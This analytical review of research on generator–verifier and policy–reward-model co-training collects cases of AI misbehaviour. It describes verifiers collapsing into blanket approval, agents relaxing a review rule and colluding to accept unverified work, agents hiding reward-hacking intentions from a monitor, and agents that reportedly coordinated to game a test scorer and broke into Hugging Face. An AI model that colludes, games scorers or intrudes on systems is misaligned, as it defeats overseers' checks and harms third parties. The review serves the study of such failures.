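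The "empty solution" loop is a different problem. If both programs in a pair are wrong, the verifier can earn full reward by rejecting both. Empty programs are the easiest to reject, so the generator might start writing them. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program.

They describe such failures as the generator and verifier "colluding", but neither failure clearly meets the condition of mutual gain. A verifier that scores everything at 0.5 doesn't raise the generator's reward, which comes from the tests, and an empty program earns the generator nothing. However, their combined reward can rise. Suppose the two rewards count equally, the generator solves one hard problem in ten, and the verifier averages 0.7, for a total of 0.8. If the generator writes only empty programs, it earns 0 and the verifier earns 1, for a total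 of 1.

It is less clear how training would produce this trade. *V1* rewards each program based on its own tests and each verdict based on its own accuracy, so a program gets no credit for being easy to judge. The loop would therefore have to arise indirectly, as training for one role changed the weights used by the other.

The evidence for both failures is also thin, since Singh and colleagues give no scores for a run that shows either one. They say that the quality of the generator's programs collapsed when they left out the threshold in a version that judged one program at a time, but they report no comparable test without the pairing rule. The pairing rule may also have a side effect. Under it, a verifier that gives every program full marks gets a reward of 0.5 on a mixed pair and 1 on a pair of correct programs, so blanket approval is rewarded more than blanket rejection. But this leniency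 doesn't increase the generator's reward, so the two roles have no shared incentive to increase it.

The gains from co-training are much better documented. Singh and colleagues gave each method eight attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning used all eight to write programs, while the co-trained model used four to write and four to judge, but the co-trained model's first-attempt accuracy was higher by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three coding benchmarks. The model that practised on its own current programs also did better on all three benchmarks than a verifier trained on programs collected beforehand, so part of the benefit came from letting the two roles change together.

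### Giving the roles opposite goals

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a related setup in which one component writes programs and another writes tests for them. A tester that can read a program can look for its particular bugs. But they argue that if one model does both jobs, letting it read the program invites "self-collusion", in which the model writes trivial tests that its own program will pass.

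Their reward formulas show why a shared total would encourage this. Let *p* be the share of new tests that the program passes. In the first round, the coder's reward is *p*. If all the tester's tests are valid, its reward is 1 − *p*/2, so harder tests increase its reward. The two rewards sum to 1 + *p*/2, which rises with *p*.

| Tests | Share passed | Coder earns | Tester earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
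| Trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The testing role earns more for harder tests, so a tester with its own weights and reward would write hard ones. A single model that fills both roles and maximises their total reward would write trivial tests instead. As with the empty-solution loop, an actual training run might not maximise the total, because the algorithm may credit each role separately.

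Wang and colleagues give self-collusion as a reason for their design, but they didn't test whether it occurs. Whenever they trained one model both to write programs and to test them, they hid the program from the testing role to prevent self-collusion.

Their own system uses two models that start from the same weights but train separately. The coder gets a higher reward when its program passes, while the tester gets a higher reward when the program fails. Opposed rewards alone would also reward the tester for writing false or impossible tests, so the system checks each test against a known correct solution. If the test's input is valid but the tester predicted the wrong output, the system substitutes the correct one. The system also saves tests that earlier programs failed and reuses them, so that further training doesn't undo earlier fixes.

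In one example, the task was to find every set of three numbers in a list that added up to a target, without listing any set twice. A program passed the human-written tests even though it sometimes repeated a set. Through training, the tester learned to write inputs full of repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

Wang and colleagues compared their system with the single model that couldn't see the programs, and with ordinary training on existing tests. The table gives average accuracy on three coding benchmarks.

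| Model size | Before training | Existing tests | One model, program hidden | Two opposed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion weights | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion weights | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

The opposed models did best at every size, but they beat the single model by at most about 1.5 points, and by only a third of a point at the largest size. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the opposed tester has separate weights and can read the program.

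In another run, which helps separate these, they hid the program from the tester in the smallest two-model system. The system's average fell to 55.00%, slightly below the single model's 55.88%, so splitting the weights alone showed no benefit. Splitting may still help if it makes it safe for the tester to read the program, but that depends on self-collusion, which nobody measured.

### Shared weights or shared reward

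The table sets out what the judging or testing role earned reward for in the main designs.

| Design | Weights | Reward for judging or testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues, no safeguards | Shared | Approval | Test score fell by about 19 points |
| Dash and colleagues, fixed copy as verifier | Separate | None | No change |
| Singh and colleagues | Shared | Agreement with ground truth | Accuracy rose |
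| Wang and colleagues, opposed models | Separate | Valid tests that programs fail | Accuracy rose |
| Wang and colleagues, difficulty unrewarded | Separate | Valid tests | Trivial tests, and the coder learned less |

Shared reward looks more dangerous than shared weights. The model in *V1* used one set of weights for both roles and improved, because ground truth determined each role's reward. In the last row of the table, the coder and tester had separate weights, yet the tester settled on trivial tests once it was no longer rewarded for difficulty. It got no extra reward when programs passed, so the two weren't colluding by the test of mutual gain. But the coder's reward rose for no good reason despite the separate weights.

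If the verifier has its own weights, φ, but is rewarded for every approval, its gradient with respect to φ is E[∇v(x, y)], which is the leniency term again. Splitting the model moves this term to another set of weights without removing it. Two separate models with a common reward for approval should therefore also drift towards approval, unless something else restrains the verifier.

Shared weights can still make matters worse. They may let a model give up reward in one role to gain more in the other, as in the empty-solution loop, even when developers reward the roles separately. They also let training for one role accidentally alter the other. An overseer who uses one model for both roles should at least reward verdicts for being correct and check them against labels the model didn't produce.

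The missing case is a separate verifier that learns and is rewarded for approving. Training a policy with a reward model that is also being updated is similar, but developers usually fit the reward model to labels rather than reward it for giving high scores. When Dash and colleagues replaced the shared verifier with a fixed copy, they separated the weights and stopped the verifier from learning. Either change could explain why the collapse didn't happen.

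Sachs and Wilcox could change how the algae spread while using the same two species. A comparable AI experiment would start several runs from the same model, with the same prompts and number of steps:

1. One set of weights, with reward for approval reinforcing both answers and verdicts.
2. One set of weights, with the same reward reinforcing only the answers.
3. Two sets of weights, with both models earning reward for approval.
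4. Two sets of weights, with the verifier fixed.

In each run, the developers would track accuracy and the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, both measured against ground truth. If the verifier became lenient in the third run about as fast as in the first, the shared reward would be enough to explain the collapse. If it became lenient in the second run, where no verdict is rewarded, the shared weights would be harmful on their own.

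## Policies and reward models that adapt to each other

A reward model trained on labels is not directly rewarded for giving high scores. But the source of those labels determines whether the policy and the reward model compete or cooperate as they adapt to each other.

Biologists call an interaction antagonistic when one side gains at the other's expense, as a parasite does from its host, and mutualistic when both sides gain. We can tell which applies to a policy and its reward model by checking whether the reward model's training objective improves when the policy's score rises. If the labels come from ground truth, it doesn't, because a wrong answer with a high score counts as an error for the reward model, and further training should lower that score. If the labels depend on what the policy produces, the objective may improve, and then nothing lowers the score.

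The test concerns undeserved gains. When the policy's answers really improve, both components and the overseer can benefit under either kind of label.

### One formula, two kinds of label

Two methods from 2025 make a useful comparison because they train their reward models with the same formula. One is the method in *Cooper*. For the other, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, let the two components supply each other's training data. In both, the reward model sees pairs of answers and learns to reduce

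loss = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

where r₊ is its score for the answer labelled better, r₋ is its score for the other answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss shrinks as the gap between the scores widens. Raising both scores equally changes nothing, so neither reward model gains from the blanket leniency behind always-yes collapse.

Suppose the policy learns a trick that lifts the score of a wrong answer from 0 to 2.

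| Source of labels | Answer labelled better | Answer labelled worse | Loss before trick | Loss after trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | A correct answer, scoring 1 | The wrong answer | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| The policy's own progress | The new policy's wrong answer | The old policy's answer, scoring 0 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The trick roughly quadruples the reward model's loss when the labels are ground truth. When the labels are based on the policy's progress, it cuts the loss by about four-fifths, and training then reinforces the high score.

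### Labels from reference answers

In *Cooper*, the policy writes 16 answers to each maths problem, and the reward model scores them using the dataset's reference answer. After the policy updates, the reward model trains on one pair of answers per problem. For the better answer, the method picks one of the policy's answers that a program called Math-Verify has matched to the reference answer. To make the worse answer, a language model rewrites the better one so that it reaches a wrong result, and Math-Verify confirms that the result no longer matches.

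Math-Verify suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. On one test set, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, although it rejected 204 correct answers because of how they were written.

By the test above, this arrangement is antagonistic, since neither component can change the reference answers. But the antagonism is weaker than it could be, because the reward model never trains on the policy's own wrong answers. If the policy attaches a misleading phrase only to wrong answers, that phrase never appears in the reward model's training pairs. The method also skips any problem on which Math-Verify accepts none of the policy's answers, so a policy that only bluffed on a problem would not be corrected there.

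Updating the reward model still made a large difference. The collapse that began around step 120 under the fixed reward model left accuracy on the MATH500 test at 29.70%, compared with 58.05% under the updated one. A second starting model showed the same pattern. Its average over five maths tests fell from 38.50% to 24.80% with the fixed reward model, but rose to 42.69% with the updated one.

An overseer would have had little warning from the reward model's own test results. The fixed version's benchmark accuracy was 89.42%, and the updated version's stayed near 89.7% throughout training. The two did almost equally well on ordinary answers, but only the fixed version failed when policy training exploited its mistakes.

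It is less clear how much co-adaptation contributed. Training the policy directly on Math-Verify's verdicts, with no reward model, gave 57.55% on MATH500, only half a point less. The researchers also didn't try updating the reward model with labels from another source, so their results can't separate the benefit of updating from the benefit of ground truth.

### Labels from the policy's own progress

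Shi and colleagues wanted to keep a reward model up to date without paying people for new labels. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and an existing reward model, and repeated four steps:

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The policy learns to prefer a high-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.
3. The old and new versions of the policy both answer another set of prompts.
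4. The reward model learns to score the new version's answers above the old version's.

The assumption that the new policy's answers are better because it has just trained to score highly with the reward model is circular. If the reward model overrates confident language, for example, the new policy will use more of it, and the reward model will then learn that confident answers are better. The arrangement is mutualistic by the test above.

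It nevertheless worked well in the main experiment. On AlpacaEval-2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated training against a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more data for the policy. The reward model also improved, from 84.7 to 87.0 on a benchmark of preference judgements, mostly because it got better at judging reasoning. GPT-4 is a learned judge, so these win rates aren't ground truth, but it was outside the training loop.

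On a set of school maths problems with known answers, however, accuracy fell from 75.21% to 70.67%. Training against a fixed reward model lowered it slightly more, to 69.71%, so co-adaptation probably wasn't the cause.

There is also some evidence that the reward model's improvement wasn't specific to the policy it was trained with. Shi and colleagues used it to train a different policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose win rate reached 46.8%, compared with 42.0% under the original reward model. Collusion between the reward model and the first policy would be unlikely to produce this gain in another policy.

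Several safeguards limit drift. Each update of the reward model starts from the original weights, so errors can't build up in the weights. The training data also includes pairs that the original reward model labelled. When choosing answers for the policy to imitate, the method takes the shortest of those with above-average scores, so that answers don't grow longer.

The remaining safeguards depend on the current reward model's scores. The method discards a pair if the reward model strongly prefers the old policy's answer. It saves the policy every 50 steps and keeps the version that most often outscores the previous policy on 2,000 prompts. If the best version wins fewer than 60% of these comparisons, training stops. A trick that fools the reward model would pass all these checks, because it raises the new policy's scores.

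A longer run shows how this could go wrong.

| Iteration | Wins against previous policy, by reward model's scores | AlpacaEval-2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth iteration the reward model still favoured the new policy, while GPT-4 rated it clearly worse. The 60% rule would have stopped training in time, but by a margin of only a few points. If the reward model had overrated the new answers slightly more, training would have continued despite the decline. Shi and colleagues describe this run as repeated training of the policy and don't make clear whether the reward model was also changing, so it may show ordinary reward hacking rather than a joint failure.

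### The warning about hidden reward hacking

Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that if a policy and its evaluator adapt closely to each other without any external check, they might "converge on a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". Each would stop changing in response to the other, while the policy continued to exploit the evaluator in a way that was harder to spot.

The survey's main example is an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues on coding agents. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning caught a lot of reward hacking. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training signal, some agents learned to leave their intentions out of their reasoning and kept cheating. This shows that reward hacking can become hidden, but in the survey's account only the policy adapts, in response to the monitor.

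In other experiments, the joint failure is easy to see. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes training a model both to answer and to verify without ground-truth labels. The verifier came to reject nearly everything, and final-answer accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. Training the verifier on equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, together with a different learning algorithm, prevented the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses a still tighter loop, in which the model's most common answer serves as the label. The model uses the same weights for many problems, so learning on one affects the others and can contribute to a collapse.

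No published experiment appears to have shown the stable, hidden outcome that Wang and colleagues fear. Showing it would require a policy that scores well with its current reward model, does badly on ground truth, and loses much of its score when an earlier copy of the reward model scores it instead. The exploit would also have to escape checks that caught earlier exploits. Such an outcome is plausible under labels like those in Mutual-Taught.

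### Building in rivalry

One response is to give the evaluator an opponent. In Wang and colleagues' method, APO, the reward model and the policy take turns training against each other. Prover–verifier games use the same idea with more explicit roles. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) introduced the original version, in which a prover was trained to persuade a verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. The verifier was trained to reach the correct answer, so the two had conflicting incentives whenever the prover's answer was false.

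*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) applied this to language models solving school maths problems. A "helpful" prover was trained to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that it would accept. The verifier was trained on correctness labels, so its loss rose whenever it accepted a wrong solution. The helpful prover and the verifier could both gain, but only from correct solutions.

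Kirchner and colleagues found that, as training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The game thus made honest work easier to check but also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. An overseer who uses the method must not deploy the sneaky prover.

Training the helpful prover to write for a weak verifier also made it less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged. A separate "translator" rewrites its solutions to make them easier to check, while a "sneaky" translator argues for wrong answers. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer, so it can avoid that answer and focus on making a wrong one convincing.

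The paper analyses a version of the game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators then give their best response. It proves that, at equilibrium, the translator faithfully represents the original solution, and the verifier accepts good proofs and rejects bad ones. But real training may not reach that equilibrium. A learned verifier has faced only the attacks that its opponents found, and a stronger opponent may find others. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this work with Self-Proving Models, where people write the verifier by hand and require it to resist every possible prover.

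Rivalry also doesn't remove the need for ground truth, because without correct labels the verifier has no independent way to learn that a sneaky solution is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues left versions of their method that use few or no correct labels to future work.

### The Red Queen and the Red King

A host evolves resistance to a parasite, the parasite evolves a way around it, and the host must adapt again. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The side that adapts faster should spend more time ahead.

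Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, modelled such a contest and found that faster evolution helped a species over the long run, whether it came from shorter generations, more mutation, stronger selection or a larger population. Real contests can be less clear-cut, and *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* gives numerical examples in which either species can be ahead.

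Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that the slower-evolving partner in a mutualism was likely to get the larger share of the benefits. In the game they used, each partner either insists on its preferred arrangement or yields to the other's.

| Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 1 gets | Partner 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists | Yields | 2 | 1 |
| Yields | Insists | 1 | 2 |
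| Insists | Insists | 0 | 0 |
| Yields | Yields | k | k |

Suppose half of each population insists at first, and k is 1.5. Insisting then pays 1 on average and yielding pays 1.25, so yielding spreads in both populations, and more quickly in the one that evolves faster. Once fewer than a third of the faster population insists, members of the slower population do better by insisting, and their population ends up with a payoff of 2 while the faster one gets 1. Bergstrom and Lachmann write in a related book chapter that slow evolution "ties the hands" of a species and so helps it to bargain.

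If k is 0.5, speed helps instead. Insisting still gives 1 but yielding gives only 0.75, so both populations begin to insist more. The faster one passes 60% insisting first, and from then on the slower one does better by yielding.

*A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions* (Damore and Gore, 2011) explains the contrast with antagonism. When symbionts evolve much faster than their host, the result is the same as if the host had moved first. This helps the host in a mutualism, because the partner adjusts to whatever the host does, but hurts it in a contest, because the opponent can choose the best reply.

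In later models, either the faster- or the slower-evolving species could have the advantage, depending on the extra reward for cooperation and the number of partners. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, studied a mutualism in which one species evolved eight times more slowly than the other. The faster species got the larger share when cooperation brought no extra reward, but the slower one did once the reward was large enough. A slow host interacting with many fast symbionts tended to do better than the symbionts, whereas fast symbionts had the advantage when many hosts and many symbionts interacted. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, had also found that adding players could favour faster evolution.

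Veller and colleagues found that the side that benefits more in the short run could benefit less in the long run, because rare mutations eventually move the populations from one arrangement to the other. The long-run division of benefits depended on the strength of selection and on population sizes, but not on generation time.

### What this suggests about update rates

Applying these models to AI training is an inference. With ground-truth labels, the Red Queen effect suggests updating the reward model often relative to the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula that points the same way. If the policy moves a total distance d from its starting behaviour, and developers refresh the reward model k times along the way, the final true score is

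R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

where α and β are constants estimated from experiments. With β above zero, each doubling of k adds the same amount, about 0.69βd, so each single refresh adds less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran repeated rounds with a simulated source of true scores and found that the gains began to level off after three. But each refresh also brings in new labels, so neither work separates the value of faster updates from the value of more information.

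When labels depend on the policy, the Red King effect suggests that a slowly changing reward model might hold the policy closer to the preferences it started with. Mutual-Taught partly fits this pattern, since each round updates the policy twice and the reward model once. However, the effect can reverse depending on the payoffs, and nobody has measured the equivalent of k for a policy and a reward model. A larger share for the reward model also isn't necessarily better for the overseer.

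A component's "update rate" can mean how often developers update it or how large each update is. More frequent updates resemble shorter generations, while larger ones may be closer to stronger selection. Veller and colleagues found that, in the long run, stronger selection changed how a mutualism divided its benefits, but shorter generations did not.

The closest experiments compare a partner that learns with one that doesn't. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more and more errors as the generator improved, and updating both gave better results on all five benchmarks. In *JoMoHa* (2026), one model performs tasks and another writes its harness, the program that manages the first model's work. Both learn from the same task outcome. On one task, a later version of the first model succeeded in 14 turns without a harness but reached its 50-turn limit with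 an old harness.

These results show that joint performance can suffer when one partner falls behind the other. They don't show which partner would gain more if both kept learning at different speeds, so the Red King prediction remains untested for AI components. Slowing a reward model down because of that prediction would be risky. If the policy turned out to be a rival, the reward model would be as exposed to exploitation as the fixed one in *Cooper*.

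## Agents that check each other's work repeatedly

Agents can also learn to collude through memory alone, as two agents did in a study by Luo and colleagues. The agents played a game that Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang introduced in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026).

### A rule that leaves only rejection

Two copies of the same model play ten episodes, each with four steps:

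1. Each agent uses tools to solve its own task, such as finding a bug in some code. A log records every tool call.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages, with at most 200 characters in each message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Both agents see their reward and whether each verdict was right. Each then writes a private reflection, which stays in its memory.

Logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but five messages hold only about 1,000. An agent may accept only after receiving its partner's complete log, so every acceptance breaks the rule.

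The reward doesn't depend on the rule. Both agents get 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth.

An episode is collusive if both agents accept. Across ten models, agents started accepting each other's unverified work in 93.6% of runs. On the ten task sequences Luo and colleagues used for testing, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (91.5%) and colluded in 82% of episodes. All ten models solved at least 82% of their tasks, so they faced similar incentives, and most of the variation probably comes from how each model responded to them.

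### Why accepting without evidence pays

Suppose the partner's work is correct with probability p. Without the log, an agent can expect 10p points from accepting and 10(1 − p) from rejecting, so accepting gives the higher expected score whenever p is above one half. Luo and colleagues' base model (the model before they trained it) solved about 87% of its tasks. At that rate, an agent would average 8.7 points from accepting and 1.3 from rejecting.

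Both agents collect points for both verdicts, so each also gains when its partner accepts.

| Verdicts | Expected points for each agent |
|---|---|
| Both reject | 2.6 |
| One accepts | 10.0 |
| Both accept | 17.4 |

Accepting adds 7.4 points whatever the partner does, so the agents would benefit from it even in a single episode. They don't need the threat of later retaliation that sustains cooperation in many repeated games. Repetition matters because it gives them time to learn that accepting helps. The shared points resemble partner fidelity feedback in biology, though this comparison is an inference.

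Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether the reward was necessary for collusion, using a version of the game with two rounds of messages and only code-checking tasks. Fifteen pairs from each of three models played ten episodes with no reward, and none of the pairs colluded.

An obvious remedy is to penalise agents for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues analyse a reward of +1 for accepting correct work and −(1 + λ) for accepting incorrect work, where λ is the extra penalty. Rejecting earns −1 if the work was correct and +1 if it wasn't. Without the log, the expected rewards are:

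- Accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)
- Reject: (1 − p) − p

Rejecting is better only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

| Share of partner's work that is correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The penalty has to grow without limit because a cautious agent rejects more and more good work for each bad piece it catches. At 99%, it rejects 99 correct answers to catch one wrong one. Developers would also need to know p, which differs between tasks and shifts during training. And with a very large penalty, a few rare mistakes would dominate the reward and make learning erratic. However, this is an argument about incentives, and Luo and colleagues didn't train a model with such a penalty, so they haven't shown how badly it would do in practice.

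### From contradiction to acceptance

In Luo and colleagues' run of the base model, the agents at first followed the rule, but the feedback marked 91% of their rejections as wrong. In 78% of those cases, the agent wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule, for example by deciding it could accept an answer that matched its own findings. After such a reflection, it accepted in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% when the reflection did not relax the rule. After an unsupported acceptance earned points, the agent accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time.

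An agent's chance of giving in rose from 30% after its first contradicted rejection to 83% after its third. More than half of the agents had accepted without the log by the third episode, and all of them had by the sixth.

Records from the original study show the same order of events. Of 100 agents running Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without evidence, as did all 100 running Claude Opus 4.6. When a Claude agent was still rejecting, it accepted in the next episode 97.2% of the time after a relaxing reflection and never after any other kind.

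A reflection that comes before an acceptance doesn't necessarily cause it, since an agent already inclined to accept might write a looser reflection. Luo and colleagues also used keywords to identify the relaxing reflections in their own run, so some may be misclassified.

The base models adapted through memory, not co-training, so each new run began with agents that followed the rule. Cahyono found that established pairs often kept colluding after the reward stopped, but never did if their memories were wiped when it stopped. Luo and colleagues argue that using the game's reward to update weights would reinforce the same behaviour. The arithmetic supports their argument, but they didn't test it experimentally.

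### Collusion or a sensible response

Accepting work may just be sensible. The rule blocks every acceptance, but the feedback correctly shows that most rejections were mistaken, so the agents adjust. Cahyono calls this "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed", and sees a problem only in how it later persists. In one test, Cahyono told colluding agents that complete logs could now get through and gave them deliberately faulty work to check. They rejected it in 133 of 135 cases, so they could still check work properly when they had the means.

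But the agents could have followed the original rule by rejecting. Their instructions were to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", which put the rule ahead of reward. The impossible rule also doesn't fully explain why agents accepted. When Luo and colleagues ran a version in which agents could send the whole log, the base model still accepted without it in 47.5% of verdicts. Some of those logs were nearly complete or in a slightly different format, but the figure was still 35% under a more lenient check.

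The agents didn't find a good substitute for the log. When messages were too short to carry the log, the base model accepted 21 of 26 wrong answers and 124 of 174 correct ones. It was no more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, so its verdicts didn't help the overseer decide which answers to trust.

Whether this is collusion depends on what the overseer wants. Both agents gain from accepting each other's work, and each would do worse with a new partner, whose early rejections would cut its expected reward from 17.4 to 10. The harder condition to assess is harm to the overseer. Suppose the overseer gains 1 from each correct answer the agents accept, loses c from each wrong one they accept, and gets nothing from rejections. With 87% of answers correct, the overseer does better if the agents accept everything than if they reject everything, unless c is above 0.87/0.13, or about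 6.7.

An overseer might therefore prefer the pair that breaks the rule when reviewing rough drafts, but probably not when reviewing changes to a bank's payment software, and in that case the pair is colluding. Even then, the overseer is partly to blame, because it rewarded the agents for breaking a rule it had set.

### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues' training method, PROVE, leaves the game as it is but uses a different reward to determine how the agents' weights change.

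| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by one point, however reliable the partner is. With the log, an agent that judges correctly more than half the time earns more than 0 on average, so rejecting everything isn't the best strategy either. A program determines whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and checking that at least 99% of them appear word for word in the partner's messages.

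It is also hard to assign credit or blame to an agent's individual actions, because a run can contain hundreds of model calls but only two verdicts per episode. A common method, group-relative policy optimisation, runs the same tasks several times and reinforces every call in the runs that score above average. Suppose three of four runs each contain one unsupported acceptance and score −1, while the fourth contains two and scores −2. The average is −1.25, so training would reinforce every call in the first three runs, including the unsupported acceptances.

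PROVE instead compares each call with the same call in the other runs:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward for the call, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that call across the runs. (A small constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) A positive advantage makes the call more likely in future. Each kind of call has its own reward.

| Call | Reward |
|---|---|
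| Verdict | Its score in the table above |
| Message | The average score of both agents' verdicts |
| Reflection | The score of the agent's next verdict |
| Work on the agent's own task | +1 if the answer is correct, −1 if it isn't |

The reward for reflections targets the step at which agents usually relax the rule. If every run makes the same choice, r equals μ and the agents learn nothing from that call, so training needs episodes in which some agents have begun to give in. Collusion in the base model first appeared between the second and sixth episodes, so Luo and colleagues trained on six-episode runs. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 of these runs, changing only a small set of added weights, and tested it on ten-episode runs with tasks not used in training.

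| Measure, when the log can't get through | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Verdicts that accept wrong answers | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The remaining 1% is one episode out of 100. After seven episodes of rejecting, one agent planned to find another way to get the log "or simply accept her task if she accepts mine". Both agents went back to rejecting in the next episode.

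The trained agents were under the same pressure as before, since the feedback marked 86% of their rejections as wrong. But they relaxed the rule in only 32% of the reflections that followed, and when they relaxed it, they accepted in the next episode just 9% of the time.

In the version where agents could send the whole log, the trained model accepted 92.3% of the time after receiving it, almost exactly as often as the base model, so it hadn't simply learned to reject. However, it also accepted without the complete log in 33% of verdicts, or 21% under the more forgiving check. The 1% figure therefore applies only where the log can never get through. Some of these acceptances may be honest mistakes, because a reviewer has no copy of the log to compare with what arrives. Across both versions of the game, task success fell by half a point, with a 95% interval from a fall of 5.2 points to a rise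 of 4.0, so a small loss is still possible.

### Which parts of the remedy matter

Luo and colleagues tested one part of their method by leaving out the reward for an agent's work on its own task. They compared the models after four rounds of weight updates, a third of the full training.

| Training | Collusive episodes | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 85.8% |
| Without the task reward | 25.0% | 80.8% |
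| Full method | 8.3% | 86.7% |

These rates cover six episodes, so the untrained model had less time to drift into collusion. Training only the reviewing side made the model worse at its own tasks, because the same weights do both jobs. This fits the results of *V1*, where one model improved in two roles, each with a reward based on ground truth. The other parts of the method had no comparable test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from rewarding evidence and how much from judging each call separately.

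Another experiment paired trained agents with untrained ones.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's verdicts that accept without the log |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 72.5% |
| Trained | Untrained | 8.5% |
| Untrained | Trained | 69.0% |
| Trained | Trained | 5.5% |

Training one agent in a pair prevents most collusion, because collusion requires both agents to accept. When one agent was trained and the other wasn't, both accepted in only 8.5% of episodes. An overseer therefore doesn't need to train every agent, though the untrained one will still approve work without evidence.

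The untrained agent accepted almost as often beside a partner that nearly always rejected as it did beside one that usually accepted. This suggests that the two agents in an ordinary pair learn the same behaviour in parallel from the feedback, with little adjustment to each other. In CycleGAN, by contrast, one network had to learn to read what the other had hidden.

The training also worked when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule and when they halved or doubled the message limit. The collusion rate was at most 1.7% in these tests, compared with at least 40% for the base model. But every test involved only two agents at a time, playing the same game under essentially the same rule. The method also needs evidence that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passed its tests or a dataset arrived. A program can't confirm that a reviewer weighed an argument fairly. The agents must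 also be unable to tamper with the record that the program checks, which may be hard to guarantee outside a simple game.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another worked together against a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what they did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

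They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

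The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them on impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

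OpenAI identifies four contributing behaviours: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It believes the communication began as a side effect of training other agents to work together. Serious cases became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI hadn't applied its usual monitoring to these tests.

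The agents clearly harmed the overseer. They undermined OpenAI's test, broke into another company's systems and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The other two conditions for collusion are harder to establish.

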